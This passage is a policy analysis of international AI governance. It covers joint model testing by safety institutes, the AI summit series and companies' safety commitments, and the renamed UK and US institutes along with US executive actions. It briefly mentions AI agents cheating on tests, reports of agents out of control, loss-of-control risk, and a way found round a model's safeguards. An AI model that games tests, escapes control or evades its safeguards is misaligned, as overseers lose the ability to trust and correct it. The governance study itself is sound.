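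A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Looser groupings can sometimes avoid such obstacles. Cihon and colleagues cite the claim that an American-led partnership on climate and clean development obtained voluntary commitments from countries not bound by the Kyoto Protocol. They also warn of "a fate worse than fragmentation", in which a central body turns out badly and blocks better attempts for years.

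They argue at about the same length against having many centres. Powerful states can go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization over the protests of developing countries. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, until its members amended it. Poor countries also cannot afford to send experts to every meeting.

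Ostrom's examples may also be a poor guide to AI because people who share a fishery can often see who is out on the water, while a government cannot easily see what a company is training in another country's data centre. The government therefore has less reason to trust that everyone else is holding back.

A more recent criticism concerns the Network itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of the Network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing to the third test, but the records do not show it running a model in any of the three. They do not show Canada running one either, which suggests that a lack of money is not the whole explanation. A network with no formal authority can still leave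 most decisions to a few members, and the others have no vote to overrule them.

### When two institutes disagree

A loose network is easiest to defend while its members agree. In the Network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, there was a small disagreement. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests, and their scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code, traced the gap to differences in how they had limited and read the model's answers, and corrected it. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two.

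The second disagreement had no such fix. It came from SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, to see whether a model will make one up. The score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results:

| Institute | How it questioned the model | Score (%) |
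|---|---|---|
| United States | No worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four worked examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No worked examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |

The British and American margins of error were under half a point, so chance does not explain the gap between their scores, and neither institute had made a mistake. The Americans had spent extra time finding instructions that brought out the model's best performance, while the British had deliberately kept theirs simple. The institutes discussed the trade-offs and reported the range of scores.

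That was enough, because nothing depended on the answer. But suppose the test had measured how well a model could help with a cyberattack, and governments had agreed that any model scoring 80 or more needed extra safeguards before release. The company would need to add safeguards only under the American result, so it would naturally prefer the British one. This is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already objected that the British and American institutes do not use standardised methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute*.

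The Network's 2026 guidance helps a little. It advises testers to mark answers consistently but lets them vary the questioning to suit what they want to learn. It also warns that a badly chosen prompt reveals little about what a model could do. That favours the American approach in tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker would also look for the best prompt. But the guidance also warns against tuning a test so closely that the result misleads, and the British could argue that the Americans had done so. The Network has no director, panel or vote to settle the disagreement.

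Supporters of a loose network have two good answers. First, members can agree on a method beforehand, and the institutes have discussed registering their plans in advance. Second, members can reach a shared conclusion. In July 2026 a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US centre found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. That case was easier than most, however, because neither government was judging a company from its own country.

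The other answer is that each government can act on its own result, and three scores give everyone more information than one. An agency could declare one figure official and still be wrong, and companies would then have only one office to lobby. Acting separately works well for a product that each country can keep off its own market, but badly for a model like Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. Once one government accepts the lower score and allows the release, the model is also available in countries whose governments believed the higher one.

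### Where the two views conflict

The two views of the summits overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Velasco wants a narrow agenda on advanced AI and, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, regards much of what happened in Paris and New Delhi as a loss. But Velasco would repair the series, while Ó hÉigeartaigh would take safety elsewhere. Chatham House would welcome the move to smaller meetings as a way of making progress. Mowshowitz saw the loss of the main forum as the end of the hope that Bletchley had raised.

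The sharper conflict is over the Network. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report on its third joint exercise, says that the aim was to improve testing methods and that test results and the models' capabilities were "not the primary focus". Anyone who hoped for an early inspectorate would say that a group of safety institutes that avoids verdicts on safety has given up the most important part of its job. Supporters of a loose network would answer that this restraint is why ten governments with different policies can still work together, and why the United States has stayed.

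Cihon and colleagues suggested checking whether scattered institutions are good enough by watching whether they contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. The Network coordinates fairly well, but it hasn't settled who decides what a test result means, which is the largest gap.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025. That looks like decline if joint testing was the Network's main achievement. The members could also have moved on to written guidance, with pairs of institutes that already trust each other now doing the more sensitive tests. That might be sensible for the governments involved, but it would probably leave a central agency with fewer shared rules to take over.

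## Whether the summit series has a structure that outlasts each host

The AI summits have moved to a new country each time, and governments are still volunteering to host them. Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. This willingness to host shows that governments find the meetings worth having, but the series has a structure only if something agreed at one summit shapes the next, whoever runs it. That has happened occasionally since Bletchley, usually because somebody outside the host government made sure it did.

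### A new agenda each time

Each host since Bletchley has picked its own title and subject, and a different group of countries has signed the main declaration each time.

| Summit | Title | Emphasis | Who signed the main declaration | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU, without China | Safety commitments by companies; a plan for the Network |
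| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment, inclusion and AI in the public interest | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | A general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Access to AI and its use in health care and education | 86 countries and two organisations at first, later 91 signatories | A non-binding declaration; company commitments on usage data and languages |
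| Geneva, June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Prosperity and trustworthy use | Not yet held | Not yet held |

On the second day in Seoul, ministers from a larger group of countries also agreed to a separate statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reported that 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop common thresholds for the risks of advanced AI. Such thresholds could have mattered a great deal for a future agency, which could hardly tell a company to stop until governments had decided what was too dangerous. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration set any, and no official of the series was responsible for following up on them.

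The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came about six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow after sixteen months. Longer gaps give a host more time to prepare, but earlier promises also go longer without follow-up.

### What became of the Seoul promises

The companies' promises in Seoul are the best test of whether anything carries over from one summit to the next, because the next summit was their deadline. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the eight-part text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, during training. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable,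 explain how it had chosen them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. A company that could not bring the risk back below the threshold would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would also publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, showing how it was keeping these promises.

Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. It could change its approach if it publicly explained why, and it could withhold sensitive commercial details. The companies agreed to share more with trusted bodies, such as the government of the country where they were headquartered, but they did not agree to report to the next summit or its host.

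Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the government was still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

The first count came from outside the summits, in a civil society tracker that appeared just after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the tracker's findings that six of the sixteen original companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. By late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models, showed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published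 a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

Ten of those twelve frameworks came from original signatories, the same number that the tracker had rated as fully or partly compliant in February. This suggests that few of the companies that missed the Paris deadline caught up afterwards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the missing companies included all three Chinese signatories. Mistral, a French company, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were also missing. So France, the host at the deadline, and the UAE, the host in 2028, each had a domestic company that had not done what it promised.

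Publishing a framework also fulfills only part of the promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low scores, which they acknowledge may be natural in such a young field, but they found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

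Even so, twelve companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published frameworks that most of them would probably not have produced so soon without the summit. Legislators have also begun to write these frameworks into reporting requirements for AI companies. A promise made at a summit can therefore last if lawmakers take it up.

### Two ways to read New Delhi

The New Delhi summit is the main evidence that the series has recovered from the split in Paris. The United States, Britain and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration. China did not join the Seoul Declaration but signed the Paris one, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts, while the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. In February 2026 all three endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the first summit text they had all accepted since Bletchley.

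Their signatures were not automatic, since two of the three had refused to sign the Paris statement, which was not binding either. There may also have been late bargaining in New Delhi. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that people expected the text on the Friday and that it came out late on Saturday. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI safety, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign. He hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

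A less flattering explanation is that India won the signatures by leaving out anything a major power might object to. The declaration covers wider access to AI, its use in health care and education, and ethical safeguards, but gives few details about how to achieve them. In his speech at the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and invited other countries to build on American technology instead. The United States could therefore endorse the declaration without changing its policy.

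The companies' new promises also left out the thresholds and severe risks that companies had addressed in Seoul. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced by the Indian government, companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in neglected languages and cultures. Both would be useful, and the language testing responds to a real complaint from poorer countries. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that people had discussed risks such as loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of this discussion reached the official outcome.

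The United States obtained firmer cooperation from India that week, but outside the declaration. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips, whose members already included Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. This suggests that the American government prefers to work through a group it leads when it wants other countries to commit to something on AI.

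The three governments seem to have signed in New Delhi because they had to agree on less than at Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration was just as unenforceable, but in it they acknowledged that advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. The recovery in participation is still real, and it's useful for a forum, since the Swiss can now ask American and Chinese officials to build on a document that both have signed. It is weak evidence for an agency, because none of the three governments has yet agreed through the series to spend much money or give up much freedom of action.

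### The plans for Geneva

The Swiss government has already changed its emphasis while preparing for the Geneva summit. When President Guy Parmelin announced the summit in February 2026, the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) said it would highlight international law and fundamental rights. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that Parmelin wanted to work towards commonly accepted global rules and urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance.

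In July, Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, announced the summit's dates at a UN meeting on AI governance. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Rösti wanted the summit to help all countries, including developing ones, take part in AI, and to promote governance that worked in practice. The same month, a La Télé headline described Switzerland as favouring minimal governance of AI at the summit.

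The Swiss Federal Council followed with the official plan on 12 August, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are to make AI a driver of prosperity and progress for all and to ensure its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is back among the stated aims, though the announcement mentions neither frontier models nor international law. The organisers may still add both, since *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes the plan as open to new developments. It also announces preparatory events for governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

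The Federal Council expects the main event to cost about six million francs. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate to coordinate the preparations, bring in senior participants and encourage new initiatives. Gianotti was Director-General of CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. CERN has a founding treaty, member states and a common budget, which the summits lack.

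The hosts and many of the people they have consulted say they want results that last beyond the event. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which reports on a roundtable and written submissions, found support for practical tools that would stay useful afterwards. Such tools might well outlast the Swiss organisers if a university or standards body maintained them. But building them would not by itself give the series more structure, because the next host could ignore them.

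### How a country becomes the host

No written rule decides who hosts, but the Swiss announcements show how a country can become the host. In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) said that the government intended to hold a summit and had told two departments to start preparing in cooperation with India. In January 2026, the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) said that the preparations were complete and the money secured, but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit a few weeks later. Parmelin told a session of leaders and ministers there that Switzerland was ready to host, Swissinfo reported. Neither Swiss announcement mentions a vote or a rival bid.

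A country therefore seems to become host by offering early, finding the money and getting on well with the current host. Early offers help with planning. Switzerland had almost two years between volunteering and opening its summit, and the series now has a host for the summit after next. But the other participants get no formal chance to ask a candidate, before it takes over, what it intends to do about earlier promises. The method also favours countries that can pay for a large international event themselves.

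The UAE's role in the Geneva summit shows the trouble with leaving such roles informal. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), which carried a report from the UAE's state news agency, said the UAE would co-chair the summit with Switzerland. Parmelin spoke only of working with the UAE, and the official Swiss plan published in August mentions no co-chair.

### What gets lost between hosts

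The summits have no permanent secretariat, so the work passes mainly between consecutive hosts. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, Switzerland prepared with India, and the UAE will have some part in the Geneva summit before hosting its own. This works reasonably well for practical matters, because the previous host can hand over a guest list, advice on drafting a declaration and the names of officials in other capitals, and has no reason to withhold them.

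Relying on the previous host for information works badly for promises more than one summit old. An official preparing the 2028 summit could ask the Swiss what happened in Geneva. But to find out what became of the risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul, the official would have to track down the British or South Koreans who worked on them four years earlier, many of whom will have changed jobs. The official would also have little reason to look, because a host gains more from announcing something new than from reporting that an old promise has lapsed.

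Researchers and campaigners have done some of this work, as the counts of company frameworks show. Partnership on AI, the non-profit that has said it will track past commitments, has also arranged regular calls to develop recommendations for the Swiss hosts. These efforts make it easier to see who has broken a promise. But a non-profit cannot put a broken promise on the agenda or require a minister to answer for it, and its interest may fade before the next summit. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues called the series an "improvised sequence of summits", and the handovers have mostly fitted that description since.

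### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, has lasted better than anything else the summits have produced. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, in time for Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris. Two short updates followed that autumn to keep up with the pace of AI. AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quotes Bengio as saying that governments needed current evidence. In the second update, published in November as part of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the scientists did some of the checking that the summits had left undone and counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced safety frameworks.

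The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel includes every country that has hosted a summit, as well as Switzerland, the UAE and China. The United States is not on the panel, though researchers at American universities such as Stanford and Harvard helped write the report.

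The panel can comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it can be published without governments agreeing on a response. This helps explain why it survived the changes in the summits' agenda. The Paris organisers could give it little prominence, but they could not stop its publication or rewrite its findings.

The other reason is that the report's staff did not change with the host. Over those two years, the summits moved from South Korea to France and then India, but most of the people who organised the report stayed in London. The report lists nine secretariat members at the UK institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the copyright, and enquiries go to the British technology department. Britain commissioned the report, so it probably also pays most of the cost.

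People who want to build on the summits can cite the report as evidence that a small permanent staff can keep a shared task going even when hosts lose interest. But most of the staff belong to one national institute, and the British government could reassign them without asking any other participant.

If Britain stopped paying, the report could survive. Mila's five staff know how it works, Bengio might still be willing to lead it, and other governments on the panel or private donors could replace the money. Anyone could reuse the earlier editions, because Britain publishes them under an open licence. But somebody would have to rebuild the office that manages more than thirty nominees and several rounds of comments from companies, campaigners and outside experts. A new edition might come out late, perhaps too late for the summit it was meant to inform. A donor-funded version could be just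 as good scientifically, but officials might find it easier to ignore.

The UN's new scientific panel on AI could replace part of the report, but perhaps not the part that matters most for an agency. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel's work, and left out subjects the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, environmental effects and copyright. If the report ended and the UN panel kept to its broader remit, governments would lose their main shared account of what the most advanced systems can do and how they might go wrong.

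### The six tests applied to the summits

The summits do poorly on the six tests of institutional thickness, though not equally poorly on all of them.

The summit series has no standing staff of its own. Gianotti's appointment is for the Geneva summit, and the UAE will choose its own organisers. The closest equivalent is the secretariat of the scientific report, whose fourteen members could probably do much of the record-keeping that the summits need. At present they support the report and have no authority to follow up on ministers' promises.

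The summit series has no budget of its own, so each host pays. The Swiss government will cover the Geneva summit from its existing budget, with contributions from third parties. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti is confident the summit will succeed, despite what Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls a rather small budget. The Swiss have ruled that sponsors may not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. This is a sensible protection when the companies under discussion might also be paying for the event, but the next host is free to drop it.

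The summit series still has no written rules, so even the name is up to the host. ThePrint reported that the Swiss chose "Geneva AI Summit" because they felt it suited their tradition of neutrality. Participants have followed some customs, such as announcing the next host at the current summit, and customs can become rules over time. But these are only a few years old, and no host has yet had to follow one against its own interests.

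*Fixed membership.* The series has no formal members, only countries that choose to take part. The growth in signatories since Bletchley does not by itself amount to progress towards a worldwide body, because signing in New Delhi did not commit a country to what a smaller group had agreed in Seoul. A country can also leave simply by not signing the next text. Britain and the United States did so in Paris, with no vote, seat or money at stake.

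*A continuing agenda.* This is the only test that the series partly meets. Advanced AI has never dropped off the summits' agenda entirely, and the scientific report has brought it back to successive meetings. Safety is also one of the stated concerns for Geneva. But governments have not agreed on any item that a host must include, and an unfinished task can easily drop out, as the Seoul thresholds did.

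The summits have no delegated powers. The nearest thing to a rule is the companies' promise not to release a model that poses an intolerable risk, and each company applies that promise to itself.

By these tests, the series has barely begun to grow in the way its supporters hope. Governments could arrange even the longer list of future hosts without giving up any control.

### What would count as a real change

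A jointly funded standing office, even one with only a few staff, would be the clearest sign of growth. Money doesn't look like the main obstacle. The Geneva event's estimated cost is six million francs, which would probably pay for a small office for a year. The 29 countries on the scientific report's panel could cover that with a little over 200,000 francs each. Governments might start by sharing the cost of the report's secretariat and letting it also keep a public record of summit promises. The office would have no more power over companies than the summits have now, but Britain could no longer close it alone.

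Multi-year funding would be better evidence of a lasting structure than a single large gift. If Switzerland alone paid for an office in Geneva, the series would depend on one government instead of a changing host, much as the report depends on Britain. A fair test would be whether the office could keep running if its biggest contributor withdrew.

Participants could adopt a roadmap that binds the next host before they set up an office. Without a treaty, they could not force a host to follow the roadmap, but they could choose only hosts that accept it. The governments in Geneva could agree that any host after the UAE must report on unfinished commitments and put the most important ones on its agenda. The UAE already has the 2028 summit, so it would have to accept such a rule voluntarily. Its agreement would be stronger evidence of a lasting structure than agreement from a country still bidding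 to host.

Geneva offers an easier test before then. The Swiss could publish a list of the promises made since Bletchley, note who has kept them, and ask each company without a safety framework when it will publish one. METR and others have already compiled much of this information. The list would embarrass some governments and companies that the hosts want to attend, so a host trying to please everyone might leave it out. If Switzerland published it, the UAE would inherit a written account of what the earlier summits had left undone and would have to decide in public whether to continue the list in 2028.

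## What the UK and US institutes have done since they were renamed

A future agency would probably look to the British and American institutes for staff and methods. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

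Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's newest name therefore probably reflects this wider change in vocabulary rather than a decision about the centre. The 2025 renamings deserve more attention, because ministers used them to announce what the two offices should do.

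| | UK institute, renamed February 2025 | US centre, renamed June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From a wide range of AI risks to security and crime | From AI safety to "demonstrable" security risks, foreign AI and American competitiveness |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision, before and after | Commerce Department decision, before and after; a bill cleared a House committee in June 2026 |
| Staff | New criminal misuse team | Two directors gone in 2026, and an acting head since |
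| Budget | £100 million to start with; about $80 million a year in 2026 | $10 million in 2024; $10 million a year in 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, before and after | Voluntary; agreements with two companies, then five |
| Published work | Joint test reports before; a joint test and shared guidance in 2026 | Joint test reports before; tests of Chinese models, then mostly guidance |

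Neither renaming required a new law. A British minister announced the UK change in a speech, and an American cabinet secretary announced the US change in a press statement. A successor to either could reshape the office almost as easily.

### A narrower remit in Britain

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to work on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

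eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes this as a significant departure from the mandate of November 2023. Kyle said the opposite, that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Research on bias was a real loss, and anyone who thinks of AI safety as including discrimination has good reason to call the change a retreat. But the press release lists chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks as the institute's main concerns, and these were already at the centre of the debate about advanced AI when the institute opened.

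An institute with a security remit seems most likely to neglect the risk of loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. Police and intelligence services look for criminals and hostile states, but in this case neither is responsible. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report and said that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kyle called the institute critical to that task.

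The institute's work in 2026 partly supports this. Most of the International AI Safety Report's staff still worked at the institute in February, and the new edition covers loss of control and mass unemployment, a far wider range of risks than the press release listed. But the institute's joint test of Kimi K3 with its US counterpart in July dealt with hacking, which would fit the narrowest reading of the new name. The institute has also coordinated the Network since December 2025.

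The British government was still spending heavily on its institute more than a year after renaming it. An Associated Press investigation, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute. The original £100 million was a starting sum, not an annual budget, so the two figures do not show whether funding has risen or fallen.

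On the day of the announcement, the British government also signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services and help the economy grow. Another government unit negotiated the deal, but the institute tests Anthropic's models, and a government that wants a company's help may be slower to publish an unflattering result about it. There is no sign that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to set out the institute's independence in a more binding document than a press release.

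### The American centre's instructions

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the first American renaming on 3 June 2025. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive quoted Lutnick complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", yet national security became the centre's main business. Slides from NIST (2025) confirm that the centre would remain part of that agency and be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

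NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page sets out the centre's present duties. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It must also assess rival countries' AI systems, including any hidden backdoors, and track the state of the competition with those countries.

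The word "demonstrable" could exclude a lot. A tester can show that a model writes working attack code, but until recently loss of control was mostly a prediction. That is changing, and in November 2026 the Associated Press described "mounting reports" of AI agents out of control. The centre has also done some work related to the subject. Its research blog covers agents that cheat on tests, and a NIST list of recent work includes practices for handling incidents while developers are still training or testing a model. An official could probably justify studying loss of control under the present wording, but the wording doesn't require it.

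The last duty on the page, and the most important for a central agency, is to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An international inspectorate with power over American companies could easily be seen as imposing such regulation. The centre could still teach such a body how to test models, but under its current instructions it could hardly help that body acquire powers.

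### Access to unreleased models

The American office got its first regular access to unreleased models in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums with it. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that the agreements covered new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out two weaknesses in them: they did not require anyone to publish the tests, and they left out the other frontier companies.

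In May 2026 the renamed US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they provide for tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. It adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists the subjects of the new agreements as cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security concerns.

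Five of the leading American developers had agreed to let the centre test their models, compared with two under its old name. Companies that saw the renaming as the end of government testing would have had little reason to sign. They may have found it easier to sign with an office that promised to be on industry's side, but that promise also makes it harder for outsiders to trust the office's findings.

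### How Executive Order 14409 works

A month later President Trump created another route to the same models. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The government responded with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three bodies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA, which protects civilian networks. They had to consult several White House officials and, through the director of NIST, the commerce secretary.

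The order sets out four steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

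A developer can decline at any stage, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The 30 days also end when the trusted partners get the model, possibly some time before the public does.

The order does not guarantee NIST a part in deciding whether a model is covered. It names the officials whom the NSA's director should consult, and NIST's director is not among them. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that the order "relegated" NIST to a consultative role. They also note that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models, and that it was unclear whether the scheme would connect with CAISI's testing or run alongside it.

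BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft from May that Trump had rejected. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order is better for NIST than the draft because it adds the commerce secretary, whose department runs the testing centre, to the people to consult, though only as an adviser.

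The order is also narrower than the centre's mandate, because its benchmark measures only hacking. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, although such a model would clearly fall within the centre's mandate. The centre's agreements with the five companies remain the better way to address dangers of that kind.

### How voluntary it turned out to be

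On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said the government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The company replied that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

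Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, and on 8 July the administration cleared the model for wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat the next request as optional. The think tank is a regular critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any role for Congress or the courts.

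Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request to OpenAI. The centre may well have advised them.

The finished framework moved the decisions further from a single technical office. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that officials from across the administration would carry out the reviews, and that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights are not released. The framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which leaves little time to fix problems found in testing. The White House chose not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

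### The centre since the order

The US centre that tests frontier models lost two directors between April and July 2026, while the government was taking more interest in those models. In April the centre hired a director, and officials fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS reported in *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. According to the Associated Press, others have left too.

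The US institute's budget has hardly changed. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference work, puts the original allocation in March 2024 at $10 million, the same as the annual figure in November 2026. Over that period, the number of companies with agreements rose from two to five, and the models became far more capable and harder to test.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that officials there could alter or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They could both be right, which would make it hard for foreign governments to decide whether to rely on the centre's results.

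The same investigation found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Before it stopped, the centre had regularly published reports, including assessments of two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and papers on the statistics of AI testing and on monitoring AI systems once they are in use.

The centre has resumed some publishing. On 24 November, about two weeks after the investigation appeared, it released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what its user could already do. The guidance is useful, and other institutes can adopt it. But it explains how to run a test, whereas Congress had asked for the results of tests the centre had already run.

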